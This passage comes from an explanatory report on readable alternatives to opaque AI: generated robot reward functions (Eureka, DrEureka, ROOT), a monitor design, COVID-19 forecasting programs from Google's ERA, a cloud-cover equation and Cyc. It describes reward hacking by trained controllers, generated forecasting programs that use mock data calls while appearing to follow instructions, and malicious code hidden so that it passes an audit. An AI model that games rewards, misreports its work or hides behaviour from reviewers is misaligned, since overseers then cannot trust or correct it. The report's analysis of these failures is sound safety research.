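A generated transparent model would work well as this kind of monitor. It needs only a few inputs, engineers can state exactly what it must guarantee, and the opaque controller still flies the aircraft, so its accuracy isn't lost unless the monitor intervenes too often. But run-time assurance works only if a simple backup is known to be safe. Pulling up is nearly always safe near the ground, but when two aircraft are on a collision course, the safe turn depends on where both are going, so a monitor would have to solve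 the same problem that the ACAS X tables were built to solve.

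## Specifying rewards: the Eureka system

A run-time monitor limits what an opaque controller can do after training. People can also shape the controller during training through its reward function, the formula that scores its behavior. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, receives points after each step and gradually changes to collect more points. For a robot learning to lift a cube, the reward function might give points for moving the hand toward the cube, raising the cube and holding it still.

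Reward functions are good candidates for writing as code because they usually fit on a page, they influence everything the robot learns, and the robot can still use a neural network. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) adds that the code leaves an audit trail of what people asked the robot to optimize.

Unlike a rule set, which makes the decisions itself, a reward function is used only during training. The decisions then come from a network that nobody can read. Someone who checks the reward function learns what the training encouraged, which may differ from what the network learned.

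### How Eureka writes a reward

Good rewards are hard to write by hand. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92 percent of researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89 percent said the results were less than optimal. Their system, Eureka, hands the trial and error to the language model GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, without any existing reward. The code tells it which quantities it can use, such as the positions of the fingertips.
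2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, each of which must report its components separately as well as the total. Some of them crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. For each working function, the simulator trains a new controller with PPO, the trial-and-error method described earlier.
4. A program rates each controller with a task score that people wrote, for example whether the robot hands managed to turn a cup.
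5. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, together with a list of how the task score and each component changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

A run has five rounds, and Ma and colleagues did five runs per task, so Eureka could try up to 400 reward functions for each task.

As in the steel-rolling search, the language model can use the separate components to work out what to fix. If the points for reaching a cube rise from 0.2 to 0.9 during training while the points for lifting it stay at zero, GPT-4 can keep the reaching term and rewrite the lifting term. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only task scores, without the components, results on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 percent on average.

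### The test against expert rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from a standard collection that includes walking and flying robots, and 20 required a pair of robot hands to work together. The researchers who designed the tasks had written rewards for them. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed these expert rewards on 83 percent of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52 percent.

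The 83 percent seems to include ties, since the Eureka researchers report elsewhere that Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine standard tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, or 24 of 29 in total. The training settings favored the experts because earlier researchers had tuned those settings for the expert rewards. But Eureka chose among hundreds of candidates using the same task score that later decided the comparison, and the experts presumably tried far fewer versions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) also cites a concern that generated rewards rely on what the language model already knows, which limits them on specialized tasks.

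Most of Eureka's rewards had little in common with the expert ones. In a few cases the two were negatively correlated, so one tended to give more points where the other gave fewer, and Eureka's reward still worked much better. A reviewer therefore can't reject a generated reward just because it differs from what an expert would write.

### Correcting a reward in words

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2023) also uses GPT-4 to write rewards as code, but lets people correct the results. After each round of training, a person watches a video of the robot and says what is wrong, and GPT-4 rewrites the reward. For example, if a robot told to open a cabinet pulls on the edge of the door, the person could answer "use the door handles".

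In one test, the instruction was to make a simulated four-legged robot lie down. It lay down on the wrong side because the instruction didn't specify which way up its body should be. One sentence of feedback fixed this. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, up to two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to almost 100 percent in the best case. Feedback helped much less when the first draft of the reward was poor.

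Even without feedback, the generated rewards did about as well as expert rewards or better on 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks. Xie and colleagues also moved controllers from the simulator to a real arm, which picked up and stacked cubes.

The people in this process saw the video and a graph of the learning progress but never the code. Xie and colleagues consider this an advantage, because users don't need to know programming. It also means nobody inspected the reward in the sense used here. The corrections came from testing the trained robot, and such testing would work equally well with an opaque reward. Eureka has a similar option, in which written comments on a simulated humanoid's running style led to a slower run that most of 20 people preferred to the original.

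### From the simulator to real robots

A reward that works in a simulator may be useless on a real machine. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *DrEureka* with the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot that had to walk along a five-meter track at 2 meters per second. DrEureka changes Eureka's prompt to ask for a reward that also encourages safe, smooth and stable movement. It also has the language model choose the ranges within which simulated physical properties, such as friction, vary, so that the robot learns to cope with conditions unlike the simulator's defaults. To keep these ranges realistic, a program first tests which values the robot can handle.

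| Reward | Variation in simulated physics | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | Chosen by experts | 1.32 |
| Eureka's, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 |
| DrEureka's, with safety instruction | None | 1.21 |
| DrEureka's, with safety instruction | Chosen by the model after tests | 1.66 |
| DrEureka's, with safety instruction | Chosen by the model without tests | 0.09 |

Neither the second nor the third row includes variation in physics, so the safety instruction seems to account for the whole difference between a robot that doesn't move and one that walks. The 1.66 is an average over 16 versions, and the best one reached 1.83.

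Language models have improved a lot since then, and newer methods search in more elaborate ways. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six methods on up to 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Of the six, REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidates instead of only the best candidate, did best overall. The others, including Eureka, performed similarly. Only four of 30 design choices clearly helped. The researchers then combined a few simple choices into two new methods, which ranked first and second.

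The most informative recent test on real robots is *ROOT*, by Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026). Their system keeps a record of every reward it has tried, along with a video model's comments on the resulting behavior. In simulation, they asked ROOT and Eureka to make a four-legged Unitree Go2 canter, a three-beat gait. ROOT's controller scored 70.5 percent on a measure based on the order of footfalls, and Eureka's scored 0.8 percent.

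They then put a trotting controller on a real Go2 and compared it with the manufacturer's controller and with a neural network trained on a handwritten reward. ROOT's controller had the most regular steps, and it moved the joints less abruptly than the manufacturer's did. The manufacturer's controller came closer to moving diagonal legs at the same time. These results come from seven or eight trials per controller with one gait, so they don't establish that generated rewards are safer in general.

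The same study allows a rough estimate of how much a readable reward reduces performance. One of its comparison methods, LAPP, trains the robot with an opaque reward learned from a language model's preferences. Robots trained with ROOT's readable rewards scored higher on five of seven simulated tasks, about the same on the canter and clearly lower on a creeping gait. Sadikoglu and colleagues removed a handwritten part of LAPP's reward for the comparison, which may have weakened LAPP. Still, the performance gap between readable and opaque rewards looks small for movement tasks, which favors the readable reward.

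### Faults that a reader can catch

Suppose a two-legged robot gets one point for every step of the simulation in which it stays upright, plus its forward speed:

reward per step = 1 + speed

An attempt lasts 1,000 steps or until the robot falls. A robot that stands still throughout earns 1,000 points, while one that runs at speed 3 and falls after 200 steps earns 200 × (1 + 3) = 800. Standing still therefore earns more, although the robot is supposed to run.

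A reader can find this fault with simple arithmetic. A perfect runner would earn 4,000, so the formula favors good running over standing. But a robot runs badly while it is learning, and bad running earns less than standing unless the robot stays up for at least 250 steps. The robot may therefore learn to stand still and never improve. Removing the point for staying upright would fix this, because standing would then earn nothing and the short run would earn 600.

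The example is close to real practice. The standard reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, also combines forward speed with a bonus for staying upright, and it subtracts a small penalty for effort.

Ma and colleagues printed a generated reward from Eureka that contains a less obvious fault. It trains a robot hand to turn an object to a target position, and one of its terms is called a penalty for angular velocity, which is the speed at which the object spins. If ω is that speed, the reward loses

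0.2 × e^(−5 × (ω − 0.5))

whenever ω is above 0.5, and nothing otherwise. At a speed of 0.51 the deduction is 0.19. At a speed of 1 it is 0.016, and at a speed of 2 it is about 0.0001. The penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, which is the opposite of what its name suggests. Someone who reads only the names of the terms would miss this, but anyone who tries two or three values will see it.

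An earlier draft of the same reward had a worse fault. It included the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip as a positive term, so the hand got more reward by keeping its fingers away. Eureka's search replaced that term with one that rewards closeness. The search probably kept the odd penalty because it is worth at most 0.2 and hardly affects the task score. A search guided by a score tends to fix the faults that lower that score and leave the rest for a reader to find.

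### What the code leaves open

Some faults depend on the simulator. Ma and colleagues explain in the DrEureka study that a robot can often get a higher simulated score by overexerting its motors. A reward for speed looks harmless on the page, and to see the danger, a reader has to know that the simulator lets the motors do things that would damage real ones or shut them down. (The scoring formula for steel rolling likewise gave no hint that a program could stall because of how the simulator rounds.)

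Many behaviors may also satisfy the same reward, including some that nobody wants. HumanoidBench, a collection of tasks for a simulated humanoid, has a handwritten reward for walking that combines an upright posture, a speed close to 1 meter per second and low effort. It doesn't specify which way the robot should face. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes 67 trained controllers for walking and crawling, nine of which earned more than 75 percent of the available reward. Two of the researchers watched videos and judged all nine unnatural. To check that the training method wasn't the cause, the team wrote simple programs that made the robot hop backward or rock in place, and these earned about as much reward.

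In another case, a simulated robot arm learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the reward supplied with the task. But at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, which could have injured a real person. Someone reading that reward might have assumed that the force was under control, because it includes terms for contact force.

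Training conditions also affect how the robot behaves. The last three rows of the table above use the same reward function, yet the robot's average speed ranges from 0.09 to 1.66 meters per second. In the slowest group, 15 of 16 controllers moved so jerkily and dangerously that many immediately triggered the motors' safety cutoff. Reading the reward function could not have distinguished these controllers from the good ones, because it was the same for all of them.

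### Who checks generated rewards

No published study appears to have measured how often people or tools find faults in generated reward functions. So the chance that inspection finds a fault (d in the weighing rule) is unknown for rewards, as it is for medical models. Most automatic checks look for simpler problems. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) describes one that runs the code briefly to catch crashes before training starts. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), which generates rewards for the video game Minecraft, has a language model review each function up to three times to check whether it fits the task. This is closer to real inspection, but the reviewer is itself opaque.

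A more demanding check compares the points a reward gives to good and bad behavior. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tried this on simulated arm tasks by testing whether each candidate reward gave more points to an expert controller than to one that moves at random. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates and was dropped.

The walker's reward shows how a faulty function can pass such a check. An expert runner earns 4,000 points, and a robot that moves at random might fall after 30 steps with about 30 points. The function passes because nobody tested it on a robot that stands still. The check would work better if a reviewer first listed some lazy or harmful ways to earn points and then had a program calculate the points for each.

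Comparing a generated reward with a trusted one doesn't help much either. The same researchers measured how far each generated reward was from the one supplied with the task, and found that this distance had almost no correlation with how well the trained robot performed.

The nearest evidence on reviewers concerns ordinary code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained language models to criticize code written by other language models (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The critics caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports. Reward functions may be harder to review, because code like the walker's has no bug in the usual sense but encourages the wrong behavior.

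### Goals that people judge by looking

Eureka works best when a program can measure success, such as the distance a robot covers or the final position of a cube. Many goals have no such measure. People can recognize a natural walk or a considerate answer, but they struggle to define them and don't always agree. When the two researchers rated the same robot videos, their scores had a correlation of 0.83 for task completion and 0.54 for naturalness.

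One solution is to turn the preference into measurements. In a trot, for example, diagonally opposite legs move together, so a program can check which feet touch the ground at the same time. Anyone can read such a rule, but it may capture only part of what people want. Sadikoglu and colleagues asked for a sideways, crab-like crawl and measured foot contacts in this way. Text2Reward's controller scored 65 percent on this measure and ROOT's scored 48 percent, but people tended to prefer ROOT's crawl to those of the other methods.

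Another solution is a written rubric, a list of criteria that a judge applies one at a time. *RDA* (2026) describes such a system for robots. A vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, divides the instruction into smaller tasks and uses images to rate the robot on each. People can read the list and see which task the robot failed.

Developers also use rubrics to train language models. For example, the rubric for a medical question about chest pain might give 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 2 for asking about other symptoms and −4 for suggesting a home remedy. An answer that recommends both an ambulance and a herbal tea would get 1 point. A doctor could check the rubric without any programming, and might object that it doesn't penalize an answer that first mentions an ambulance in its tenth paragraph.

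OpenAI's rule-based rewards, published in 2024, are similar. They train a language model to refuse dangerous requests in the right way. People write short statements about a reply, such as "it contains an apology" or "it judges the user". Another language model estimates whether each statement is true, and a weighted sum of these estimates becomes part of the reward. The statements and weights are readable, but the estimates come from an opaque model. The readable moderation policies described earlier have the same limit.

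### The parts that still need an opaque judge

A reward can be fully transparent if a program can calculate every quantity in it. This is usually possible in a simulator, which stores the exact position of every object, and for tasks such as arithmetic, where a program can compare the answer with the correct one. In other cases, some part of the reward normally requires a neural network or a person. For example, finding a cube in a camera image requires a network that recognizes objects. Judging whether a reply is condescending requires a person or a language model, and judging whether a walk looks natural requires a person's taste or a model that imitates it.

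These judges make mistakes that can lead to a bad reward, even when the reward is readable. Sadikoglu and colleagues had three video models rate the robots from 1 to 5. LAPP's trotting controller got an average of 3.94, although it scored 0.0 percent on a measure that combines staying upright, speed, leg coordination and smoothness. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the judge's ratings were least accurate for the best controllers, where they differed from the measured scores by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge is therefore least helpful late in the search, when it has to choose between good and very good behavior.

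Some of these errors come from asking the judge about things that a video doesn't show. No camera can show how hard a robot presses on someone's arm, and speed is hard to estimate when the robot moves strangely. The researchers recommend giving the judge these measurements along with the images. Designers can go further and have the code, instead of the judge, handle whatever can be measured. For example, the code could end an attempt as soon as the force exceeds a fixed limit, whatever the judge thinks of the movement. A reader can check that limit, and the judge then only has to decide whether the movement looks right.

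## Scientific models: generated forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions

Forecasting is well suited to automated search because a program can compare each forecast with the actual outcome a few weeks later, without human judgment. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system in which a language model writes scientific programs and keeps rewriting them to improve a score. One test was to forecast how many people American hospitals would admit with COVID-19. Hospitals and health departments use such forecasts to prepare for a wave of infections.

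### How the search works

ERA uses the same kind of loop as the searches for the pendulum and steel-rolling programs. Its language model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it uses past data instead of a simulator. Each COVID-19 search produced 2,000 programs.

Any of the programs written so far can be the starting point for the next one. ERA picks the one with the highest value of

r + (1/n) × √N / (1 + v)

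Here r is the program's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, n is the number of programs, v is one plus the number of later programs descended from this one, and N is the sum of v over all programs. With n = 100 and N = 400, the second term equals 0.2 / (1 + v). If the best program has 18 descendants, its value is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. A new program with a rank of 0.95 and no descendants gets 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05, so ERA works on the new one first, which keeps the search from spending all its time on one idea.

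How much the search helps depends on the language model. On a flu forecasting task, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an error of 72.7 with the search and 92.4 with the best of many separate attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors were 84.6 and 85.0.

### The test on the 2024–25 season

The benchmark was the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates. Dozens of expert teams send it forecasts every week, and the hub combines them into an ensemble. Each forecast covers four weeks in 52 states and territories and gives a range of possible values instead of a single number.

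The hub's error measure, the weighted interval score (WIS), rewards ranges that are narrow and also contain the outcome. For a single range that should contain the outcome 90 percent of the time, the score is

width + 20 × distance by which the outcome falls outside

If a program forecasts 80 to 120 admissions and the hospitals admit 100 patients, the score is the width of the range, 40. If they admit 130, the score is 40 + 20 × 10 = 240, because each of the 10 admissions above the range adds 20. The WIS is a weighted average of the scores for 11 such ranges and the error of the middle forecast. A lower WIS is better. If a forecast is a single number, its WIS is the difference between that number and the actual admissions.

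ERA's forecasts had an average WIS of 26 over the season, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble. But the test was retrospective, which gave ERA several advantages. For example, it used the admissions data as they stood on May 1, 2025, whereas the other teams had only the figures available each week. Hospitals often correct their reports, so a team forecasting live may see a fall in admissions that later turns out to be a reporting delay.

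The published schedule also suggests that test data leaked into the selection of programs. ERA chose each program by its results on six weekly forecasts and then tested it on the forecasts that followed. Each forecast covered four weeks, and the last of the six started a week before the first test forecast, so the two shared three weeks. Unless the team removed those weeks, ERA chose programs partly by how well they predicted admissions that a live forecaster could not yet have known.

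Aygün and colleagues' best-known claim, that 14 generated models beat the ensemble, comes from a separate and much smaller test on forecasts from three weeks in April 2025. They had ERA copy eight methods from other teams, combine those methods in pairs, and try ideas from two of Google's AI research tools, producing about 50 programs in all. With so many attempts and so few weeks, some may have won by luck. The best program had a WIS of 11.63, compared with 12.85 for the ensemble. It had also ranked second in the weeks used for model selection, which makes pure luck less likely. The model that won the season-long test scored 14.39 in these weeks, worse than the ensemble.

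### Live forecasts in 2025–26

A live test removes most of these doubts because outcomes can't leak before they happen. Google Research (2026) reports that Google began sending weekly flu forecasts to CDC in November 2025 and COVID-19 forecasts later that year. A CDC (2026) file of flu forecasts lists a Google ensemble among the submissions.

*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of the generated models consistently matched or beat the CDC hub ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) makes a slightly stronger claim, with a chart on which Google's forecasts have the best season average for all three viruses.

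These accounts all come from people connected with the project. Nicholas Reich, who runs the public flu and COVID-19 leaderboards, is a consultant to the project and one of Martinson's co-authors. But the forecasts were on record before the outcomes were known, and outsiders can recalculate the scores. The evidence that generated programs can forecast as well as expert teams is much stronger from the live season than from the retrospective one.

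The live rankings that Google published in April 2026 also used a different error measure, the WIS of the logarithms of admissions. On the ordinary scale, forecasting 20 admissions when there are 10 is as bad as forecasting 1,010 when there are 1,000. On the logarithmic scale, the first error is about 70 times as large as the second. Martinson and colleagues found that searching with a logarithmic measure prevents reward hacking, in which a program raises its score without doing the intended task. One plausible reason is that on the ordinary scale a program can score well by concentrating on a few large states.

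### Opaque predictors inside readable code

The generated code, which Martinson and colleagues call transparent, often fits an opaque model to the data, and that model produces the forecasts. Aygün and colleagues had experts read the 50 programs from the smaller test and write a short note on most of them. The table counts the programs whose notes mention a neural network or LightGBM, a software library for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees.

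| Origin of the program | Programs | With a neural network or LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of another team's method | 8 | at least 4 |
| Combination of two such methods | 28 | at least 8 |
| Idea from an AI research tool | 14 | at least 7 |

At least one of the 14 winners is in the last column. It came from AI co-scientist, and all four programs from that tool rely on LightGBM. The most accurate program combined an epidemic equation with averages from the same time of year in earlier seasons. Both parts are readable, so a transparent model can apparently be among the most accurate, at least for three weeks in April.

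The notes also describe faults that a reader can find in a program but that its score doesn't reveal. One program was supposed to use genetic and wastewater data, but it contains mock calls to a data service, so it never obtained any. Another simulates its outside data. The experts still marked both programs as following their instructions. A health official who knew only the first program's name might think that wastewater data supported its forecasts.

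A third program, a copy of the seasonal-average method, has a setting called "smoothing factor" that pulls every forecast toward zero. This may help in a quiet month like April and would hurt at the start of a wave. The data preparation deserves a second look too, because the team replaced missing values with zeros. A state that failed to report would look like a state without patients. (The pneumonia database had a similar fault.)

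Forecasts are scored weekly, so a fault that spoils ordinary forecasts shows up in the scores within a month or so. Scores never revealed the problem with the asthma rule. Reading the programs is therefore most useful for finding faults that matter only in unusual weeks. The reading would also have to be repeated, because ERA ran a new search for every two weeks of the retrospective season, and a reviewer would have had 14 programs to read.

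### An epidemic model in two lines

An epidemic model of the kind called mechanistic describes how the disease spreads, and its numbers have meanings outside the model. A very simple one for a state with N residents is

infections next week = R × (S / N) × infections this week

admissions next week = h × infections this week

S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, R is how many others each infected person would infect if nobody were immune, and h is the share of infected people who need hospital care. After each week, the program subtracts the new infections from S.

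Suppose N is 1,000,000, S is 800,000, R is 1.5, h is 0.02 and 5,000 people caught the disease this week. Next week there will be 1.5 × 0.8 × 5,000 = 6,000 infections and 100 admissions, and the week after that 120 admissions.

A purely statistical formula can make the same forecast. If hospitals admitted 80 people this week and will admit 100 next week, then

1.6 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 120

This formula is just as readable, but no doctor could say whether 1.6 is too high. An epidemiologist can compare h with hospital records and surveys of who has had the disease. This matters because the forecasts alone don't determine h. With 2,500 infections and an h of 0.04, the model forecasts the same 100 and 120 admissions. The two versions' forecasts differ only later, when the one with more infections runs out of people to infect.

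The meanings also allow several checks that need no data:

- Units. Infections and admissions are people per week, and R, h and S / N are pure numbers, so both sides of each line match.
- Limiting cases. Without infections this week there should be none next week, and the model agrees. When S falls below 667,000, R × S / N drops below 1 and the wave shrinks, as it should.
- Conserved quantities. The people who can still catch the disease and those who no longer can must always add up to N.
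- Behavior outside the observed range. The statistical formula has no limit. Continued for 58 weeks, it forecasts more than a million admissions a week in a state of a million people.

The third check can catch a mistake that a score would probably miss. If the programmer forgets to subtract new infections from S, the simulated epidemic never ends, but the forecast for the fourth week is only slightly higher, at 173 admissions instead of 169.

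There is little reason to insist on a mechanistic model for a four-week forecast, because being mechanistic doesn't make a model accurate. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reports that statistical models generally beat both mechanistic and machine-learning models in the seasons when teams forecast flu-like illness. In the more recent seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions, no type was consistently better.

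The case is stronger for scenario models, which CDC's *Behind the Model* distinguishes from forecasts. They explore hypothetical situations months or years ahead, such as a new variant, so a bad model can't be identified from its scores in time. Language models can already write mechanistic models. *EpidemIQs* (2025) describes AI agents that build a model, run simulations and write up the results for about $1.57 per study. Its evaluation relied partly on reviews by human experts and a language model, which are weaker evidence than a season of live forecasts.

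### An equation for cloud cover

The same difficulty arises with climate models over longer periods, because people rely on them to predict conditions that nobody has observed. The models divide the atmosphere into boxes too large to show individual clouds, so a separate formula estimates how much of each box is cloudy. That estimate affects how much heat the planet absorbs in the model, and therefore how much warming governments prepare for.

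*Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization (2023)* sought a formula that was readable by people and as accurate as neural networks. It used symbolic regression, a search over mathematical formulas that involves no language model. *Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model Through Equation Discovery (2025)* put the resulting equation into the climate model ICON-A and automatically tuned the equation's ten parameters.

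The equation adds three parts, one for humidity and temperature, one for the change in humidity with height, and one for cloud water and ice. The second part is

a³ × (g + 3b/2) × g²

where g is the change in relative humidity per meter of height, a is 592 meters and b is 2.22 per kilometer. The units work out, since a³ is in cubic meters and the rest is in "per cubic meter", which leaves a pure number.

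For air that gets drier with height, this part is largest when g equals −b, a drop in humidity of 22 percentage points over 100 meters. It then adds 1.13 to the cloud cover, where 1 means a completely overcast box. It adds nothing at a drop of 33 points and subtracts 2.2 at a drop of 40. An engineer who works this out can check whether the climate model ever produces such a layer and, if necessary, limit g.

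Without any cloud water or ice, the third part equals −1 / 0.615, or about −1.63, which is usually enough to push the total below zero, meaning no cloud. But in saturated air 40 degrees colder than the equation's reference temperature, the first part is more than 2. The equation would then predict a cloud without any water or ice, so the program around it needs its own rule for air that has neither.

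### What readability costs in accuracy

Aygün and colleagues' results on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks from seven fields, give a rough idea of the accuracy gap. On the benchmark's scale, a forecast with an error of 1 is only as accurate as repeating the value from the same point in the last cycle, such as the same day last week.

ERA wrote one program for all the tasks, using only basic software libraries. The program adds up a base level, a trend, a seasonal pattern, effects of dates and holidays, and a correction for recent errors. A reader can examine each part separately. The program's error was 0.734, which is 8 percent larger than the 0.679 of the best opaque model on the May 2025 leaderboard. When ERA could use any library and write a separate program for each task, the error fell to 0.671, mostly because of boosted trees and combinations of models.

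The real gap could be smaller or larger. The benchmark's organizers later changed their categories because test data had leaked into the training of many large forecasting models, which may have inflated the scores of the opaque models. But ERA developed its program on these same datasets, and the code shows signs of this. Its holiday feature covers the United States, Germany, China, Britain, Canada and Australia, so a shop in Brazil would get the wrong holidays, though its owner could find the reason by reading one line of the code.

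A search guided only by a score may also find programs that predict well without capturing the underlying mechanism. Aygün and colleagues describe an experiment on a simulated zebrafish whose nerve connections the researchers knew exactly. Without guidance, ERA found programs that predicted the fish's neural activity from statistical patterns. Once it had the wiring diagram, it recovered how the neurons influence one another, and Google Research adds that the resulting circuits worked for new visual stimuli. Researchers have no equivalent diagram of a real epidemic to compare a model with.

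A generated formula may also be one that the language model memorized in training. On a genetics task, ERA received no advice and wrote a program conceptually similar to ComBat, a correction method published in 2007. This is no drawback for a hospital or a climate center, and a method with a long record may even be safer. It matters to someone who takes the formula as a new scientific finding, or who expects equally good results on a problem that no textbook covers. Renaming the variables, as Kumar and colleagues did with their tables, would be an easy first test, although a language model may still recognize a famous equation from its structure.

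## Open-ended dialogue and agentic work: Cyc and its successors

A forecast of hospital admissions is a handful of numbers that can be checked within weeks. Conversation is more varied, because people ask chatbots about anything and a question can have many good answers. AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks one action at a time, face similar variety when they write software or handle somebody's email. A hidden fault in such a system could do a lot of harm, so being able to read its logic would be very useful. Cyc, the longest attempt to put general competence into readable statements, began decades before any language model could help.

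### Cyc and Watson

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense as logical statements that a computer could reason with. His earlier programs had made discoveries by applying rules of thumb, but they stopped once they had used up the rules. He thought the programs lacked the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. Encyclopedias leave such things out because their readers already know them, so Lenat's staff had to write them by hand.

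Each statement is easy to understand. In simplified form, one of them might be

if x is eating, then x is awake

If the program also has the fact that Anna is eating, it can conclude that she is awake. If it instead has the fact that she is asleep, it can conclude that she isn't eating. But some sleepwalkers eat, so somebody has to add an exception. Many statements about everyday life need several exceptions.

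Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) reports that Lenat expected Cyc to begin learning by itself, from reading texts and running scientific experiments, once it had enough statements. In 1986 he estimated that this would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice as much. Cyc had about 1 million statements by 1994 and eventually about 30 million, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. The project got all the labor he had thought it would need and produced far more statements, but Cyc never began to learn by itself as he had expected.

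MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) presented Cyc as ready for commercial use. But as Liu notes in *Cyc*, a summary of the essay, there is still no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence, and the secrecy of the company behind it made this problem worse. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, Stephen Wolfram (2023) calls Cyc a magnificent experiment that mainly showed that logic alone is not enough. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more sympathetic in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*. He doesn't expect Cyc to replace language models, but he argues that machines still need a way to represent common sense and reason about it.

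Cyc is evidence that a huge stock of readable statements doesn't produce general competence by itself. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of readable program, because Lenat's team relied on one method, hand-written logic. The project's secrecy also makes it hard to measure how far Cyc fell short.

IBM succeeded at a narrower goal with Watson, a system that answered questions in ordinary language and beat the champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Segerie and Gédéon, who count Watson as an expert system, estimate that about 15 people worked on it for about five years, or about 75 person-years. Skalse puts the time at four years. He also guesses that somebody could match Watson in an afternoon by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model. This guess is untested and probably overestimates GPT-2, which is too small to hold many obscure facts.

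### Would cheap AI labor change the outcome?

Skalse thinks the main problem with handwritten systems was how much work they took, rather than how well they performed. Many language models working together might put the equivalent of 1,000 years of work into such a system over a weekend. Segerie and Gédéon cite a forecast that the developer of a leading model in 2030 could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of work, which would cover 900 projects the size of Cyc. They want to use that work to build something more like a household robot that loads the dishwasher and cannot learn new skills, rather than a fully autonomous general AI, which they consider too dangerous even if people can read it.

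Lenat got the labor he asked for, which suggests that a shortage of labor was not Cyc's only obstacle. Language models could use the labor differently, by rewriting a program thousands of times and keeping the changes that raise its score. The steel-rolling and forecasting programs improved this way, but their scores came from a simulator or from past data. For general conversation, the score would have to come from people or from another opaque model.

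Several readers of Skalse's proposal argued that writing a general AI as readable code probably requires general intelligence. The writer would also have no examples to learn from, because nobody has built such a program. Skalse accepts that a powerful opaque model may have to come first, because his proposal only requires that people can check the program that model writes.

That check is hard because malicious code can look harmless. A reader of Segerie and Gédéon's proposal pointed to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in code that looks fine or seems to contain only an innocent mistake. The reader concluded that guarding fully against malicious code means guarding against every bug. Segerie and Gédéon would confine the opaque model that writes the code to a laboratory and release only audited code, but the audit would still have to catch any malicious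 behavior hidden in that code.

Other critics doubt that a readable general AI can exist. They argue that every known example of general competence comes from a brain or a neural network, and that the details may be too messy for anyone to follow. Skalse answers that if no readable program can do a task, researchers will never fully understand a neural network that does it either, because a full explanation could be written out as a program. This is a fair reply to anyone who hopes to understand networks completely, but a weaker one to anyone with a narrower goal, such as detecting whether a network is lying. That might be possible even if nobody could rewrite the whole network as a readable program.

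A strong, readable chess program might favor some odd feature of a position only because positions with that feature tend to win. Skalse considers such a rule acceptable as long as people can understand the rule itself. People give each other similar advice, such as to solve a maze from the end. A reader could still judge a program with ten such rules, but the combined effect of a million would be unclear even if each rule were clear.

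Both sides see some promise in mixing code with small neural networks. In chess, ordinary code could search through possible moves while a network evaluates the resulting positions. Language models could also write 1,000 small functions, each detecting a feature a player would recognize, such as a king with three pawns in front of it. A small network would then only have to weigh the results. Segerie and Gédéon's flower recognizer offers some evidence that such parts can be kept separate. They replaced its petal detector with one trained on slightly different images and saw no noticeable drop in accuracy. But the complete recognizer had a large accuracy gap, and recognizing flowers is much simpler than holding a conversation.

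The size of a general program is a separate problem. Segerie and Gédéon calculate that a person who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years, without sleeping, would learn about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code per concept, the program would have 100 million lines, about as many as they say macOS has.

People could read all 100 million lines. At 200 lines an hour and 2,000 hours a year, the job would take 250 person-years, an eighth of the labor that went into Cyc. But a team of 250 could finish in a year only if each person read a different 400,000 lines, and then nobody would be looking for faults that arise when two distant parts interact. Such faults could involve any of the 50 trillion pairs that ten million concepts form. Like the 50,000-line chess model described earlier, such a program would be legible but not transparent. This conclusion rests on a guess about the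 program's size, since nobody has written one.

### The storage argument

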